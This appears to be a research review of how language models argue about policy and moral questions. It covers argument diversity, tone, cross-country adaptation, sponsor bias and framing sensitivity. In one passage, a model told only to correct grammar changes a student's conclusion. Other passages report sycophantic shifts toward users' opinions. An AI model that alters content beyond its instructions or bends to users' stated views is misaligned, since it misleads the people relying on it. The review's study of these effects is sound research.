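In the New York Times debates, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In the Boston Review, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%. On whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models generated the argument that people should keep up essential hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued much the same, while others wrote about advertising, religious purification and differences between cultures.

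Seventy-seven percent of the models' arguments overlapped with something a human writer had said in the same New York Times debate. The match rate for public comments was far lower, probably because a specific point about one provision is harder to match than an essay's overall position.

Some features of the design favour the human writers. The models' group contains one representative argument per model, which leaves out the variation among each model's answers. The writers were also invited, presumably because they would disagree, so five people picked at random would repeat each other more. But these features seem unlikely to explain a gap of 62 points. Memorised debates are also an unlikely explanation, since the gap remained in the six most recent Boston Review forums (84.0% against 35.6%), some of which appeared after some models' training data ended.

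### What asking for variety recovered

Users can get more varied arguments by asking for them. The researchers told each model to write one essay for every human writer in the debate and to make the essays as different as possible. The unique rate within these sets rose to 45% for GPT-5.5, 53% for MiniMax, 58% for Claude, 63% for DeepSeek and 82% for Gemini, whose arguments were more varied than people's.

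The extra arguments were often not ones that people had made. A typical model covered only 50% to 55% of the distinct human arguments in the New York Times debates. Together, all five models covered 73.9%. They covered 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that one person had made.

In the debate on overcrowded national parks, for example, one of the four human writers suggested raising entrance fees to thin the crowds and pay for maintenance, but none of the models did. All five models proposed restricting access through reservations in order to put preservation first, which none of the human writers had argued.

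Overall, 40% to 52% of each model's varied arguments had no human counterpart. These may still be good arguments, because the five or so writers in a debate can't cover every good one. But a city official who asks a model for "all the arguments" about a charge would get a list that looks complete but omits some of what residents would say.

### General and hedged support

Kim and colleagues also compared the reasons that essays gave for the same conclusion. In 16 debates where people and all five models made the same main argument, 41.0% of the human supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. Asking the models for variety raised their figure to 22.9%.

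The researchers then gave the models a sketch of each human writer's main argument, background and tone. When one model wrote on behalf of several writers, 18.4% of its supporting points were unique. As with the public comments, telling a model whom to speak for did not lead it to give that person's reasons.

The human writers' reasons were more concrete than the models'. On cybersecurity, one person wrote that companies could use complex passwords and frequent software patches to prevent problems, while MiniMax wrote that security failures create "externalities", or costs to people outside the company. A human writer pointed to Hurricane Sandy, while a model was more likely to begin "Research indicates" and name no study. The models also hedged more. In yes-or-no debates, 76.1% of human essays took a strong position, compared with 63.4% of the models' essays. Asking the models for variety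 raised their share only to 66.4%.

Kim and colleagues describe the models' reasons as "portable mechanism-level abstractions". That description is based on a model judge's reading of examples from the 16 debates, so it is less solid than the counts. In 26 yes-or-no debates, model essays on opposite sides shared 12.7% of their supporting points, compared with 6.5% for human essays. This gives the description some support, since general points can serve either side. With a stricter definition of a shared point, however, both rates were below 1%.

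Training may encourage common arguments. Developers often train models with reward models, which predict which reply people would prefer. The researchers tested two reward models and four other automatic graders. All six tended to favour essays with common arguments over those with unique ones, although one did so only weakly for human-written essays. A model trained on such scores would learn to avoid unusual arguments, but the researchers did not test this by training one.

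### Vocabulary and tone

The high match rates for style suggest that models sound much like people. Studies that count words give a different impression.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had drafted in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and then revised after feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku.

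The students' own revisions typically changed the amount of emotional language by less than 5%. The models increased positive words by 37% to 54% and negative words by 24% to 38%, and cut pronouns by 40% to 60%. The models' versions also scored higher on a standard measure of analytic writing based on word counts. Even when asked to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%.

Some edits also changed the argument. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, dropped the "perhaps" and added that the country would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently.

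Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 Americans write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini. Neutral essays were 69% more common among people who let the model write much of the text than among those without access to it. But participants chose how much to use the model, and those with weaker opinions may have used it more.

Models also seem to use morally charged language more intensively than people do, according to earlier work by Carrasco-Farre cited in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026).

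Tone also depends on the instructions. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two open models produce persuasive texts in English and five other European languages. Some were rewrites of human texts, and others started from a one-sentence summary. The same four models then judged whether each text was persuasive.

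In English, persuasion detection was 9.75% better on freely written AI texts than on human ones, but 20.42% worse on AI texts written with the instruction to persuade subtly. The pattern was the same in the other languages. Modzelewski and colleagues suggest that models overdo the obvious signs of persuasion unless told not to.

These findings are compatible with the match rates for public comments. A match requires only that a feature of the model's style appear in at least one human comment on the same proposal, while word counts measure how often the feature appears. A model that cites data in every comment could match some human commenter every time and still sound far more analytic than the average one. Comments on regulations are also more formal than student essays, which leaves less room for the models' tone to differ. The models' tone therefore seems to fall within the human range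 but not to be typical of it.

The moral vocabulary is harder to reconcile with the shortage of value-based arguments. Part of the explanation may be that a text can use words like "responsible" and "harm" without stating a value that supports its conclusion. The two findings also come from different models and tasks, so they may not be comparable.

### Arguments that could be about anywhere

Neither of the two large comparisons tested whether an argument transfers to a new setting, so we can only infer how generality affects transfer. An argument without local detail would probably stay true when applied to another city. For example, "Charging for road space makes drivers consider the delays they cause" is as true of Gothenburg as of Stockholm. A model that argued this way would support congestion charges in both cities and look consistent.

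But the sentence is of little use to someone deciding about Gothenburg, because it leaves out what Cartwright calls support factors, such as whether commuters there can take a train instead. An argument that omits these local details can be reused for any city, but it may not fit any of them well.

General arguments are easier to adapt, though. The mechanism is often the part of an argument most likely to hold in another city, while an essay about Hurricane Sandy would need more changes before anyone could use it in Rotterdam. A general argument is a reasonable first draft for someone who knows the city and will add the missing premises, but it is riskier for someone who doesn't, because the text doesn't show that anything is missing.

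The human texts in both comparisons come from American institutions and publications and are overwhelmingly in English. Models are trained on a great deal of text about American politics, so this is probably an easy setting for them. A model that leaves out arguments American unions make about a safety rule may leave out even more of the arguments Finnish unions would make, but these studies can't confirm that. The studies also compare different writers on the same question, so they don't show whether a model would change its premises if the same question came from another country.

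## Experiments that change the country or the sponsor of a policy

Testing whether a model adapts its arguments to another place requires changing the country, or another detail of the setting, while keeping the rest of the question the same. Only a few researchers have done this with policy questions, and the models they tested are all older than those in use in December 2026.

### GPT-3 and other countries' values

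The earliest test, run in 2021, used GPT-3, which is now outdated. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) reports how the model summarised laws, speeches and philosophical passages from several countries. OpenAI had trained this version to predict text but had barely begun training it to follow instructions, and about 93% of its training text was in English. A summary should keep its source's values whoever reads it, so any change of values counts as an error.

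One of the texts set out the principles of Australia's 1996 firearms law, which makes owning a gun a privilege that depends on public safety. One of GPT-3's six summaries was a warning about "the confiscation of all firearms, and the end of the right to self-defense" and a call for Australians to get their representatives to vote against the law, 25 years after it had passed. Another blamed the Greens, and the other four kept the law's values reasonably well.

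GPT-3 did worse on some other texts. Ten of its 20 summaries of a 2015 speech by Angela Merkel about Germany's duties to refugees changed the speech's values, for example by calling for limits on immigration. Six of nine summaries of a feminist passage by Simone de Beauvoir also changed its values, and only one of 12 summaries of a French government text on secularism kept its meaning. But seven of eight summaries of a passage from the UN convention on discrimination against women kept its values.

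Johnson and colleagues attribute the changes to American training data, and many of the changes are in the direction this would produce. However, they chose texts whose values differ from the American mainstream and did not compare them with texts that share mainstream American values. GPT-3 also badly distorted a speech by Malcolm X, who was American, so it may simply have handled contentious texts poorly.

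The researchers suggest that UN documents held up better because many countries negotiated the wording. One of their examples, a plain sentence about the right to decide how many children to have, may also have held up because it is easy to summarise. In their other, weaker example, UNESCO tells the people who build and use AI to reduce its environmental impact, but three of the seven excerpts the researchers print from GPT-3's summaries don't mention that impact.

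Current models follow instructions to summarise much more closely, so these rates are weak evidence of how they behave. The problem may persist, though, since Claude Haiku changed a student's conclusion when asked only to correct the grammar.

### Dividing a budget for Spain and for Germany

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) varied the country in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*. In April 2026, they had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 each divide a national social budget among twelve areas, six times for Spain and six times for Germany, for a total of 48 budgets.

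The prompt gave the size of the budget and the country's main problems. Both versions mentioned an ageing population and a housing shortage. The Spanish one added youth unemployment, underfunded long-term care and rural depopulation, among other things, while the German one added the integration of more than two million refugees, the cost of the energy transition and the divide between east and west.

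On average, the models allocated 15.3% of the budget to pensions in Spain and 14.1% in Germany, compared with 40% to 45% in a reference budget based on OECD and Eurostat figures. GPT-4o allocated only about 8% to pensions in each country.

But the reference budget covers only pensions, health, family, unemployment, disability and housing, while the models also had to fund education, justice, the environment, migration and several other areas. The six reference shares add up to between 85% and 102%, which leaves little or no room for anything else. A model that copied the real balance between pensions and health would therefore still appear to underfund both.

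A fairer comparison includes only the five areas in both lists. The table uses the study's approximate averages, with the Spanish figure for pensions and the midpoints of the reference ranges.

| Area | Models, share of whole budget | Reference, share of whole budget | Models, share of the five areas | Reference, share of the five areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions | 15.3% | 42.5% | 26% | 49% |
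| Health | 18.6% | 27.5% | 31% | 32% |
| Employment | 11.2% | 5.5% | 19% | 6% |
| Housing | 8.7% | 2% | 15% | 2% |
| Family | 5.9% | 9% | 10% | 10% |

The apparent shortfalls in health and family spending disappear. The pension shortfall shrinks from a factor of 2.8 to 1.9, which is still large, and the extra money for housing and employment looks even larger.

It is also debatable whether such a gap is a mistake. Governments spend so much on pensions largely because of promises they made decades ago, but the prompt asked for a proposal, so the models may have answered with what Spain ought to spend. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán think the models favour housing because it dominates public debate and hence the training data. That may be right, but the prompt itself mentioned a housing crisis, which could have had the same effect.

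The comparison between the two countries matters more for judging warranted adaptation. GPT-4o and DeepSeek produced almost the same budget for Spain and Germany. Claude's budget changed the most. It gave pensions 25.6% in Spain and 19.7% in Germany, and health 22.4% in Spain and 25.7% in Germany.

The researchers call this coherent with the prompts, but the case for it is thin.

 

Refugees and an energy transition are not obvious reasons to move money from pensions to health, and both prompts mentioned ageing. The reference gives a single range for both countries, so we can't tell from it which way the share should have moved. Claude's German budgets also varied a lot, with pensions ranging from 15% to 26%.

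Migration is a clearer case. The models gave it an average share of 2.1% for Spain and 3.5% for Germany, a small difference that fits the mention of refugees in the German prompt.

Six runs is a small sample when answers vary this much. On identical prompts, DeepSeek gave health between 7% and 24% of Spain's budget. The study's significance tests, which compare the models with each other, don't help much either. With 24 budgets per country, the test statistic cannot exceed 23, but the study reports values up to 49.5. The researchers probably counted each sub-category of spending as a separate observation, which would make the differences look more certain than they are.

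### The same policy with a different sponsor

Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, tested two policies, changing only who supported them. One policy would create a shared online platform for customs paperwork, and the other a shared platform for reporting cyber incidents. Each description ended by naming the United States, the European Union, China or Russia as a supporter.

GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model scored every version from 0 to 100. For each version, each model gave only a score ten times and a score with a short reason ten times, for 640 scores in all. The table shows the average over both policies, first for scores given alone and then for scores given with a reason.

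| Model | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 → 82.2 | 78.6 → 82.5 | 66.6 → 70.2 | 63.2 → 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.0 → 72.0 | 72.0 → 72.0 | 54.5 → 53.9 | 56.9 → 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 → 85.0 | 83.0 → 81.2 | 49.9 → 69.2 | 36.2 → 52.2 |
| DeepSeek | 85.2 → 74.8 | 83.5 → 74.5 | 84.8 → 61.5 | 81.0 → 47.8 |

When the models gave only a number, three of the four scored policies backed by China or Russia well below the Western-backed versions. The fourth, DeepSeek, showed no significant difference between sponsors.

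A policy's sponsor can be relevant to its merits. If a government has a record of hacking its neighbours, those neighbours have reason to worry about sharing reports of their security weaknesses on a platform it backs. They have much less reason to worry about sharing customs forms. Claude's scores roughly follow this distinction. It scored the customs platform 8 points lower with China as sponsor than with the United States, and 1 point lower with Russia. For the cyber platform, the gaps were about 27 and 29 points. Gemini scored the customs platform 48.5 points lower when Russia supported it, which is much harder to defend.

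Even Claude's pattern is only partly reassuring. The descriptions mentioned only that a sponsor supported the platform, not that it ran the platform or had access to its data. Hare's test also requires a rule that names no country. "Be wary of sponsors that spy on their partners" meets that requirement, but a model that follows it must also apply it to the United States. In the reasons Chupilkin quotes, the models mostly treated American and European support as a sign of credibility, though an official in Brazil or India might not.

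The experiment had no version without a sponsor, so the gap could come from models raising scores for Western support, lowering them for the others, or both. The prompt also described the task as a survey simulation and told the models not to express a personal opinion, so some of the scores may be guesses about how the public would react.

### What happens when a model has to give reasons

Asking for a reason changed how DeepSeek and Gemini judged the same policy, although it should not have. DeepSeek's score fell by 23.3 points for policies backed by China and 33.3 for those backed by Russia, compared with about 10 for the United States and the European Union. Its reasons mentioned trust, data sharing and possible "ulterior motives". Gemini became 19.4 points more favourable to policies backed by China and 16.0 points more favourable to those backed by Russia, while GPT-5 barely changed.

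The prompt asked for the score first and the reason second. If the models kept to that order, writing the reason could not have affected the score, so the request for a reason must have changed it. Either way, a bias test that asks DeepSeek only for scores would miss a large effect, and one that always asks Gemini for explanations would underestimate the effect there.

Chupilkin tested only two policies, both technical and moderate. Repeating each question ten times shows how much a model's answer varies, but not whether the pattern holds for other policies, such as a trade embargo.

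*Need or Reputation?* (2026) offers a way to separate the effect of a relevant fact, here a country's income, from the effect of a label. Models had to choose between two people requesting access to something, one from the Global North and one from the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. GPT, Gemini and Claude models chose people from the Global South less often the richer their country was, so they seem to have responded to need. Two small open models, Gemma and Llama, largely ignored income and chose the person from the Global South only 11% to 13% of the time even when the two countries were equally rich.

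### Recommendations for particular places

The study closest to the congestion charge is *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (Yan, Dai and Nie, 2025), which simulated referendums in Chicago and Houston with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models played residents of different communities and voted on 27 ways to pay for public transport, each a mix of fares, sales tax and fees for drivers. In Houston, GPT-4o's voters preferred lower taxes and higher driver fees than in Chicago.

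The researchers think this hints at an awareness of local politics. Low taxes fit Houston's reputation, but high driver fees are surprising in a city where most people depend on their cars. Perhaps the simulated voters needed another source of money once they had rejected the tax.

Tests outside Europe and North America are rarer. *What Would an LLM Do?* (Le Coz, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 dilemmas about homelessness for each of four cities (Barcelona, Johannesburg, South Bend in Indiana, and Macau) and ten "universal" dilemmas set in no particular place. Each dilemma has four policy options, and local experts in every city except Macau ranked the options for some of the dilemmas.

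GPT-4.1 made the same first choice as local experts 50% of the time in Barcelona and South Bend and 55% of the time in Johannesburg, compared with 25% for guessing. The model's agreement with experts is about as high as one could expect, because two experts from the same city agreed only 20% to 50% of the time.

On the ten universal dilemmas, GPT-4.1 agreed with the South Bend expert on six, the Barcelona expert on four and the Johannesburg expert on two. The model may treat American conditions as the default, though Le Coz and colleagues present this only as a hypothesis. With one expert per city and so few dilemmas, the differences could also reflect the three experts' personal views.

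Four other models agreed more with the main Johannesburg expert when prompted to consider the local context, even if the dilemma already described Johannesburg. They may have had relevant information about the city that they didn't use without that instruction. GPT-4.1 tended to put immediate physical safety first in every city, while the experts more often chose options that built skills or social ties. For people living in their cars in South Bend, it chose a monitored car park, and the expert chose grants to help them move into stable rooms.

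GPT-4.1 also wrote most of the dilemmas and options, in English, although the researchers and experts reviewed them. The local and universal dilemmas were different questions, so the study never tested the same argument in two places.

Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, examined a single country in more depth. They took ten Chinese papers on social security, removed the recommendations and had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 write new ones in Chinese. Three experts then ranked both models' recommendations and the originals without knowing who had written which. DeepSeek-R1's recommendations ranked first for nine of the ten papers, and GPT-4o's ranked last for nine.

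The researchers credit DeepSeek's lead partly to Chinese training data. GPT-4o did miss local constraints. For example, it proposed more carers for disabled elderly people without addressing China's shortage of three million qualified carers. But DeepSeek-R1, unlike GPT-4o, writes out its reasoning before it answers, and that alone might explain the gap. The comparison with people is less reliable still, because the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 to condense the human recommendations into bullet points. Other experts checked that the bullet points kept the meaning, but some of the detail that the judges valued may have been lost. One of the three researchers also worked for a Chinese AI company.

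DeepSeek's winning advice on delivery riders attempted argument transfer by citing Germany's "mini-jobs", which exempt people on very low pay from social security contributions, as a model for China. Whether this would work depends partly on who would cover the lost contributions. The experts counted reference cases as a strength, so a foreign example could have helped DeepSeek's ranking whether or not its premises held in China. They also criticised DeepSeek's proposals in general for being expensive and hard to carry out, which are the kinds of problem that a careful transfer should reveal.

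### Warnings about generic advice

Several researchers expect models to give different regions much the same advice. Kim, Koo and Jung (2023), in *Can we trust large language models to summarize food policy research papers*, warn that models might overlook climate and water supply and propose similar food policies for places that need different ones. The worry is plausible, but they didn't test it. Their experiment compared three ways of summarising one research paper, and none of the summaries fully captured the paper's purpose.

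Benson (2023), in *Exploring the potential of customized AI chatbots in food policy research*, gave a chatbot about two dozen documents and concluded that it was useful only for "first cut" information and that country-specific detail should be left to human experts. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) predicts that models will give vague descriptions, invented figures or refusals when asked about countries that rarely appear in their training data.

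In *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) put four questions about development to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot between September 2025 and February 2026. Asked how aid organisations should work in African countries, all four recommended local ownership, capacity building and accountability to the people receiving aid. None of these answers addressed whether aid can bring about development at all, which African economists have long debated. Only one of the 16 answers mentioned *Dead Aid*, Dambisa Moyo's book against aid, and only to note that a debate exists.

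McKenna and Tshuma asked about a whole continent or about developing countries in general, which invites a general answer. The models might have given more specific answers if they had been asked about Kenya and Senegal separately. Still, all four chatbots gave much the same list.

A model can also adapt to a category of country, such as an income group, instead of the individual country. In *Classifying and Tracking International Aid Contribution Towards SDGs* (2025), a model emphasised basic services for low-income countries and institutions for middle-income ones such as Nigeria. But it missed that South Korea, as a donor, draws up a separate strategy for each country it helps. Income is relevant, but two countries with the same income can need different policies.

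### A direct test of argument transfer

This body of evidence is very small. The budget study covers two countries in Western Europe, the sponsor study covers two policies, and the homelessness study covers ten expert-ranked dilemmas per city. Other recent work has a different aim. *PolicyLLM* (2026) tests how well models understand Chinese and American policy, and *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compares six models with the official rationales for Romanian bills. None of these studies gave a model an argument that works in one place and checked how the model handled each premise in another place.

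Such an experiment would be fairly simple. The researcher would give a model the case for Stockholm's congestion charge and ask it to write one for another city. In half the cases, the new city would differ only in name. In the other half, only a quarter of commuters there would use public transport. Everything else, including the language, would stay the same. The score could be:

T = P(model replaces the premise | premise is false there) − P(model replaces the premise | premise is still true there)

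Suppose the model replaces the premise about public transport in 80 of 100 cities where it is false and in 15 of 100 cities where it still holds. Then T is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65. A model scores 0 if it never changes its argument or if it rewrites everything whenever the city's name changes. Changing the sponsor instead of the city's name would test for the effect that Chupilkin found.

The researcher should run the test both with the transport figures in the prompt and with only the name of a real city. A model that succeeds with the figures and fails without them can transfer an argument but lacks, or fails to retrieve, enough information about the place. Comparing Gothenburg with cities such as Kampala or Lima would show whether this failure is more common for countries that rarely appear in the training data.

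*Left Leaning Models* (2025) asks models to rate five economic policies while systematically varying the policies' predicted effects on growth, unemployment, inequality and other outcomes. A researcher could use the same format to vary local conditions. Local experts would still have to check the answers, but they should judge whether each premise is true of their city, since they are more likely to agree on that than on which policy is best.

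## Tests within one language: wording, narrator and deployment setting

If rewording a question in English changes a model's answer, translating it into Swedish may change the answer simply because a translation is also a rewording. Someone who compares one English wording with one Swedish wording would then wrongly attribute the whole change to language. Researchers therefore need to know how stable a model's answers are within one language before they compare two. They have mostly tested this on personal moral dilemmas, so the results apply to policy questions such as taxes and tolls only by analogy.

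### A survey of 8,000 questions

Early results were fairly reassuring. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) tested models including GPT-4o and Llama 3 on about 8,000 questions covering more than 300 topics. They compared each model's answers across paraphrases, different questions on the same topic, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and four languages (English, Chinese, German and Japanese). These models are now more than two years old.

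Their measure compares the probabilities that a model assigns to supporting and opposing something, rather than counting how often its verdict flips. A model that assigns support a probability of 90% under one wording and 60% under another loses some consistency, although its verdict is the same.

The large models were relatively consistent on all four comparisons. On paraphrases and related questions, they were at least as consistent as the 165 people who answered the controversial American questions. But they were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. Some of this inconsistency is sensible, because a person can think euthanasia is immoral and still want it to be legal.

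Base models, which have had only the first stage of training, were more consistent than the finished chatbots and about equally consistent on every topic. The second stage may introduce some of the differences between topics. But a base model could also score well by favoring no side strongly on any topic, because similar probabilities raise the score.

The researchers drew different lessons in *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. Yang called the large models' answers "pretty consistent", while Moore stressed how inconsistent they were on controversial topics and concluded that people shouldn't ascribe values to the models on those topics. Moore's point matters more for policy advice, because few people ask a chatbot to argue for something everyone already supports.

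### Neutral and loaded rewording

More recent studies suggest that the kind of rewording matters a great deal. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested three frontier models on clinical decisions in which values conflicted, and found no significant effect from plain paraphrase. When the researchers reworded only the phrases that expressed those values, fewer than 9% of decisions changed on average, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 3% that changed when the models saw the identical text again. Reversing the values in the case changed many more decisions, as it should.

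In *Framing Matters* (2026), which covers six model families, retelling a story in value-laden terms changed the models' decisions about 21 percentage points more often than paraphrasing it did. Retelling it more vividly changed them no more often than paraphrasing.

Some models are much more sensitive than others. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) had models choose which of two patients should get treatment. Information about race flipped GPT-5-mini's choice in 61% of cases with neutral wording and 92% with moralised wording. The other three models were less affected. Information about who was a caregiver changed GPT-5-mini's recommendations by 81 points when it judged cases in pairs, but by only 2.5 points when it judged them separately.

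A faithful translation can introduce loaded wording. The usual Swedish word for Stockholm's congestion charge is *trängselskatt*, which literally means "congestion tax". If a model supports the charge less in Swedish than in English, the word "tax" may be the reason. Asking in English about a "congestion tax" would test this.

### One dilemma in several versions

The largest of these experiments, by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in 11 ways, and four other models from 2024 and 2025 made 129,156 judgements of the rewritten posts. The researchers also varied the instructions for a smaller sample. The table shows averages over the four models, and its last three rows are based on 100 unedited posts.

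| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (the same post again) | 8.3% |
| Trivial edit, such as a remark about the weather | 7.5% |
| Added persuasion cue, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| First person, without the forum's vocabulary | 21.3% |
| Third person | 27.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after it | 22.8% |
| Same instructions, moved out of the user's message | 22.5% |
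| No instructions, only the post | 55.0% |

In one post, the narrator's girlfriend, who gets severe anxiety from caffeine, asks for Earl Grey. The narrator asks if she is sure and tries to change her mind, and she feels judged. The narrator ends the post by asking whether it was wrong to question her. Three of the four models said nobody was at fault, and the fourth did not blame the narrator either.

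The researchers then replaced the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three of the four models switched to blaming the narrator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet now called the narrator "paternalistic", although the narrator's actions had not changed. The models changed their verdict on this post 26 times in all, and 24 of those changes were from not blaming the narrator to blaming them.

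Across all the posts, self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 points, the opposite of what flattery would do. Mentioning that other people disapproved raised it by 4.3 points. Some of the cues also add evidence, so a changed verdict isn't necessarily a mistake.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that models treat the narrator's perspective as morally informative. The combined flip rate of 24.3% for the two narrator versions overstates the evidence for this. The first-person version keeps the same narrator and removes only the forum's vocabulary, yet it changed 21.3% of verdicts. Switching to the third person raised that rate by 6 percentage points. The models also received different instructions for each version, and elsewhere in the study, changing the instructions alone flipped more than a fifth of verdicts.

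The effect of the instructions is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to infer a model's values from a test. When forced to choose a verdict, the models blamed the narrator in 38.2% of cases, but when they saw only the post, they blamed the narrator in 9.2% and mostly offered support and practical advice. A model sorted these free replies into verdicts, and two human annotators agreed with each other on only 66% of a sample, so the 55% flip rate is probably too high. Still, people usually consult a chatbot without asking for a verdict from a fixed list.

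Verdicts were least stable in ambiguous cases, where the models also gave different answers when shown the same text more than once. Of the verdicts that flipped after a rewrite, 58% switched between assigning the narrator some blame and assigning none.

### Reasoning first, and the user's own opinion

Models that write out their reasoning before answering were not clearly more consistent. Four of them, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, changed 19.4% of their verdicts in the same kind of test. Newer models' verdicts seem to depend less on whether the model reasons first. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five frontier models with reasoning switched on and off. The verdict changed in 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. The ethical theory a model named as its basis changed more often than its verdict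 did.

A user who states an opinion can also change a model's answer. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which tested ten models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, reports that an opposing opinion from the user shifted moral answers by 12 to 13 percentage points on average, compared with 2 to 3 points for an insult or an expression of doubt. For eight of the ten models, rewording the opinion changed its effect by at most 1 point, which suggests they were responding to the opinion rather than its wording. But rewording a hedged objection moved Sonnet 5's answers by 20 points, so exact wording can still matter in recent models.

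### "Should" and "should not"

A simple way to check a model's consistency is to ask it about both a statement and its negation. A model that agrees that a city should charge drivers ought to disagree that the city should not charge them. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) applied this check to 16 models and 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The models had to agree or disagree that he "should rob the store" and, separately, that he "should not rob the store".

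Agreeing with the first statement or disagreeing with the second counts as endorsing the action. The table shows average endorsement over all 14 dilemmas.

| Models | "Should" | "Should not" |
|---|---|---|
| Four small open models, such as Llama 3.2 1B | 24% | 77% |
| Eight American commercial models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25% | 34% |
| Four Chinese models, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% | 21% |

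The small models disagreed with about three quarters of the statements whether or not someone had advised against the act, which is closer to a habit of saying "disagree" than to a moral view. This habit made them appear to turn in favour of robbery and similar acts after such advice. The American models were much steadier on average, but their apparent endorsement of the robbery rose from 40% to 98%.

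This scoring also overstates endorsement. Two people read 198 replies along with the reasons the models gave. Of the 102 replies scored as endorsements, 39 (38%) did not endorse the action, and in 25 of those the reasoning opposed it. Across all the replies, 13% contained reasoning that contradicted the verdict. The models had to give the verdict first, which may have contributed.

Based on the human labels, the estimated share of real endorsements was 34% for "should" and 26% for "should not". The agree-or-disagree scores, averaged over the 16 models, changed more and in the opposite direction, from roughly 28% for "should" to 42% for "should not". However, 198 replies is a small sample. GPT-4o mini could not replace the human readers because it never used the labels for uncertain or refused answers.

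Elkins and Chun also calculate a sensitivity index for each model:

NSI = highest endorsement rate − lowest endorsement rate

The rates come from four phrasings, and a score of 0 means that phrasing made no difference. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.18, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.42 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71. Grok 4.1 scored 0.47 without reasoning and 0.20 with it. Two of the phrasings also mention a goal, such as saving the daughter, so the index measures more than negation. It is also based on the agree-or-disagree scores and is best read as an upper limit.

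### Changes that also move people

A shift in judgment between contexts can be reasonable. Most people would be more willing to smuggle illegal medicine for their own child than for a stranger, and many would defend the difference. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on changes of this kind. They started with dilemmas about breaking a moral rule and varied them in three ways. One version spelled out the harm that breaking the rule would prevent, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with family or other people close to the decision-maker.

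Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that followed the rules strictly in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others. The researchers averaged over several question formats and both orders of the options, so question wording and option order are unlikely to explain the shifts.

The study also tested 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. Their answers shifted by 12.2 points when family was involved, 10.5 when suffering was described vividly and 8.3 when consequences were made explicit. Most models responded most strongly to consequences. A model that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift on the same dilemmas as they did. Across dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.5's shifts correlated with people's at 0.40 for consequences but only 0.09 for family relationships.

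A model that matches people's judgements may still be wrong, though. A utilitarian would say that the human shift is itself a mistake, because a stranger's child counts as much as one's own. Vivid detail is even harder to defend as a reason to change a judgement, because "terrified screams" add little that the reader didn't already know. People's moral judgements also shift with wording and the order of scenarios. Whether models shift more is unsettled, according to *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026).

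The result for vivid descriptions seems to conflict with the null result in *Framing Matters*. This may be because Sauter and Schirmer measured changes in probability, and a shift of a few percentage points often does not change the verdict.

### The same choice in a news article or a Reddit post

People often ask models to write speeches, opinion pieces and other texts that require value judgements. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the type of text changes those judgements. They collected over 1.2 million choices between pairs of options from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Small 4, a Qwen3 model and two Llama 3 models. Each model chose between the same pairs with no stated task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script.

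In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has better "vibes" or is more democratic. For the larger Llama model, changing the setting produced a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for paraphrasing. All five models favoured the Global South more in the video script than in their other settings, and the Global North more when they had no stated task, so a test without a stated task is not a neutral baseline.

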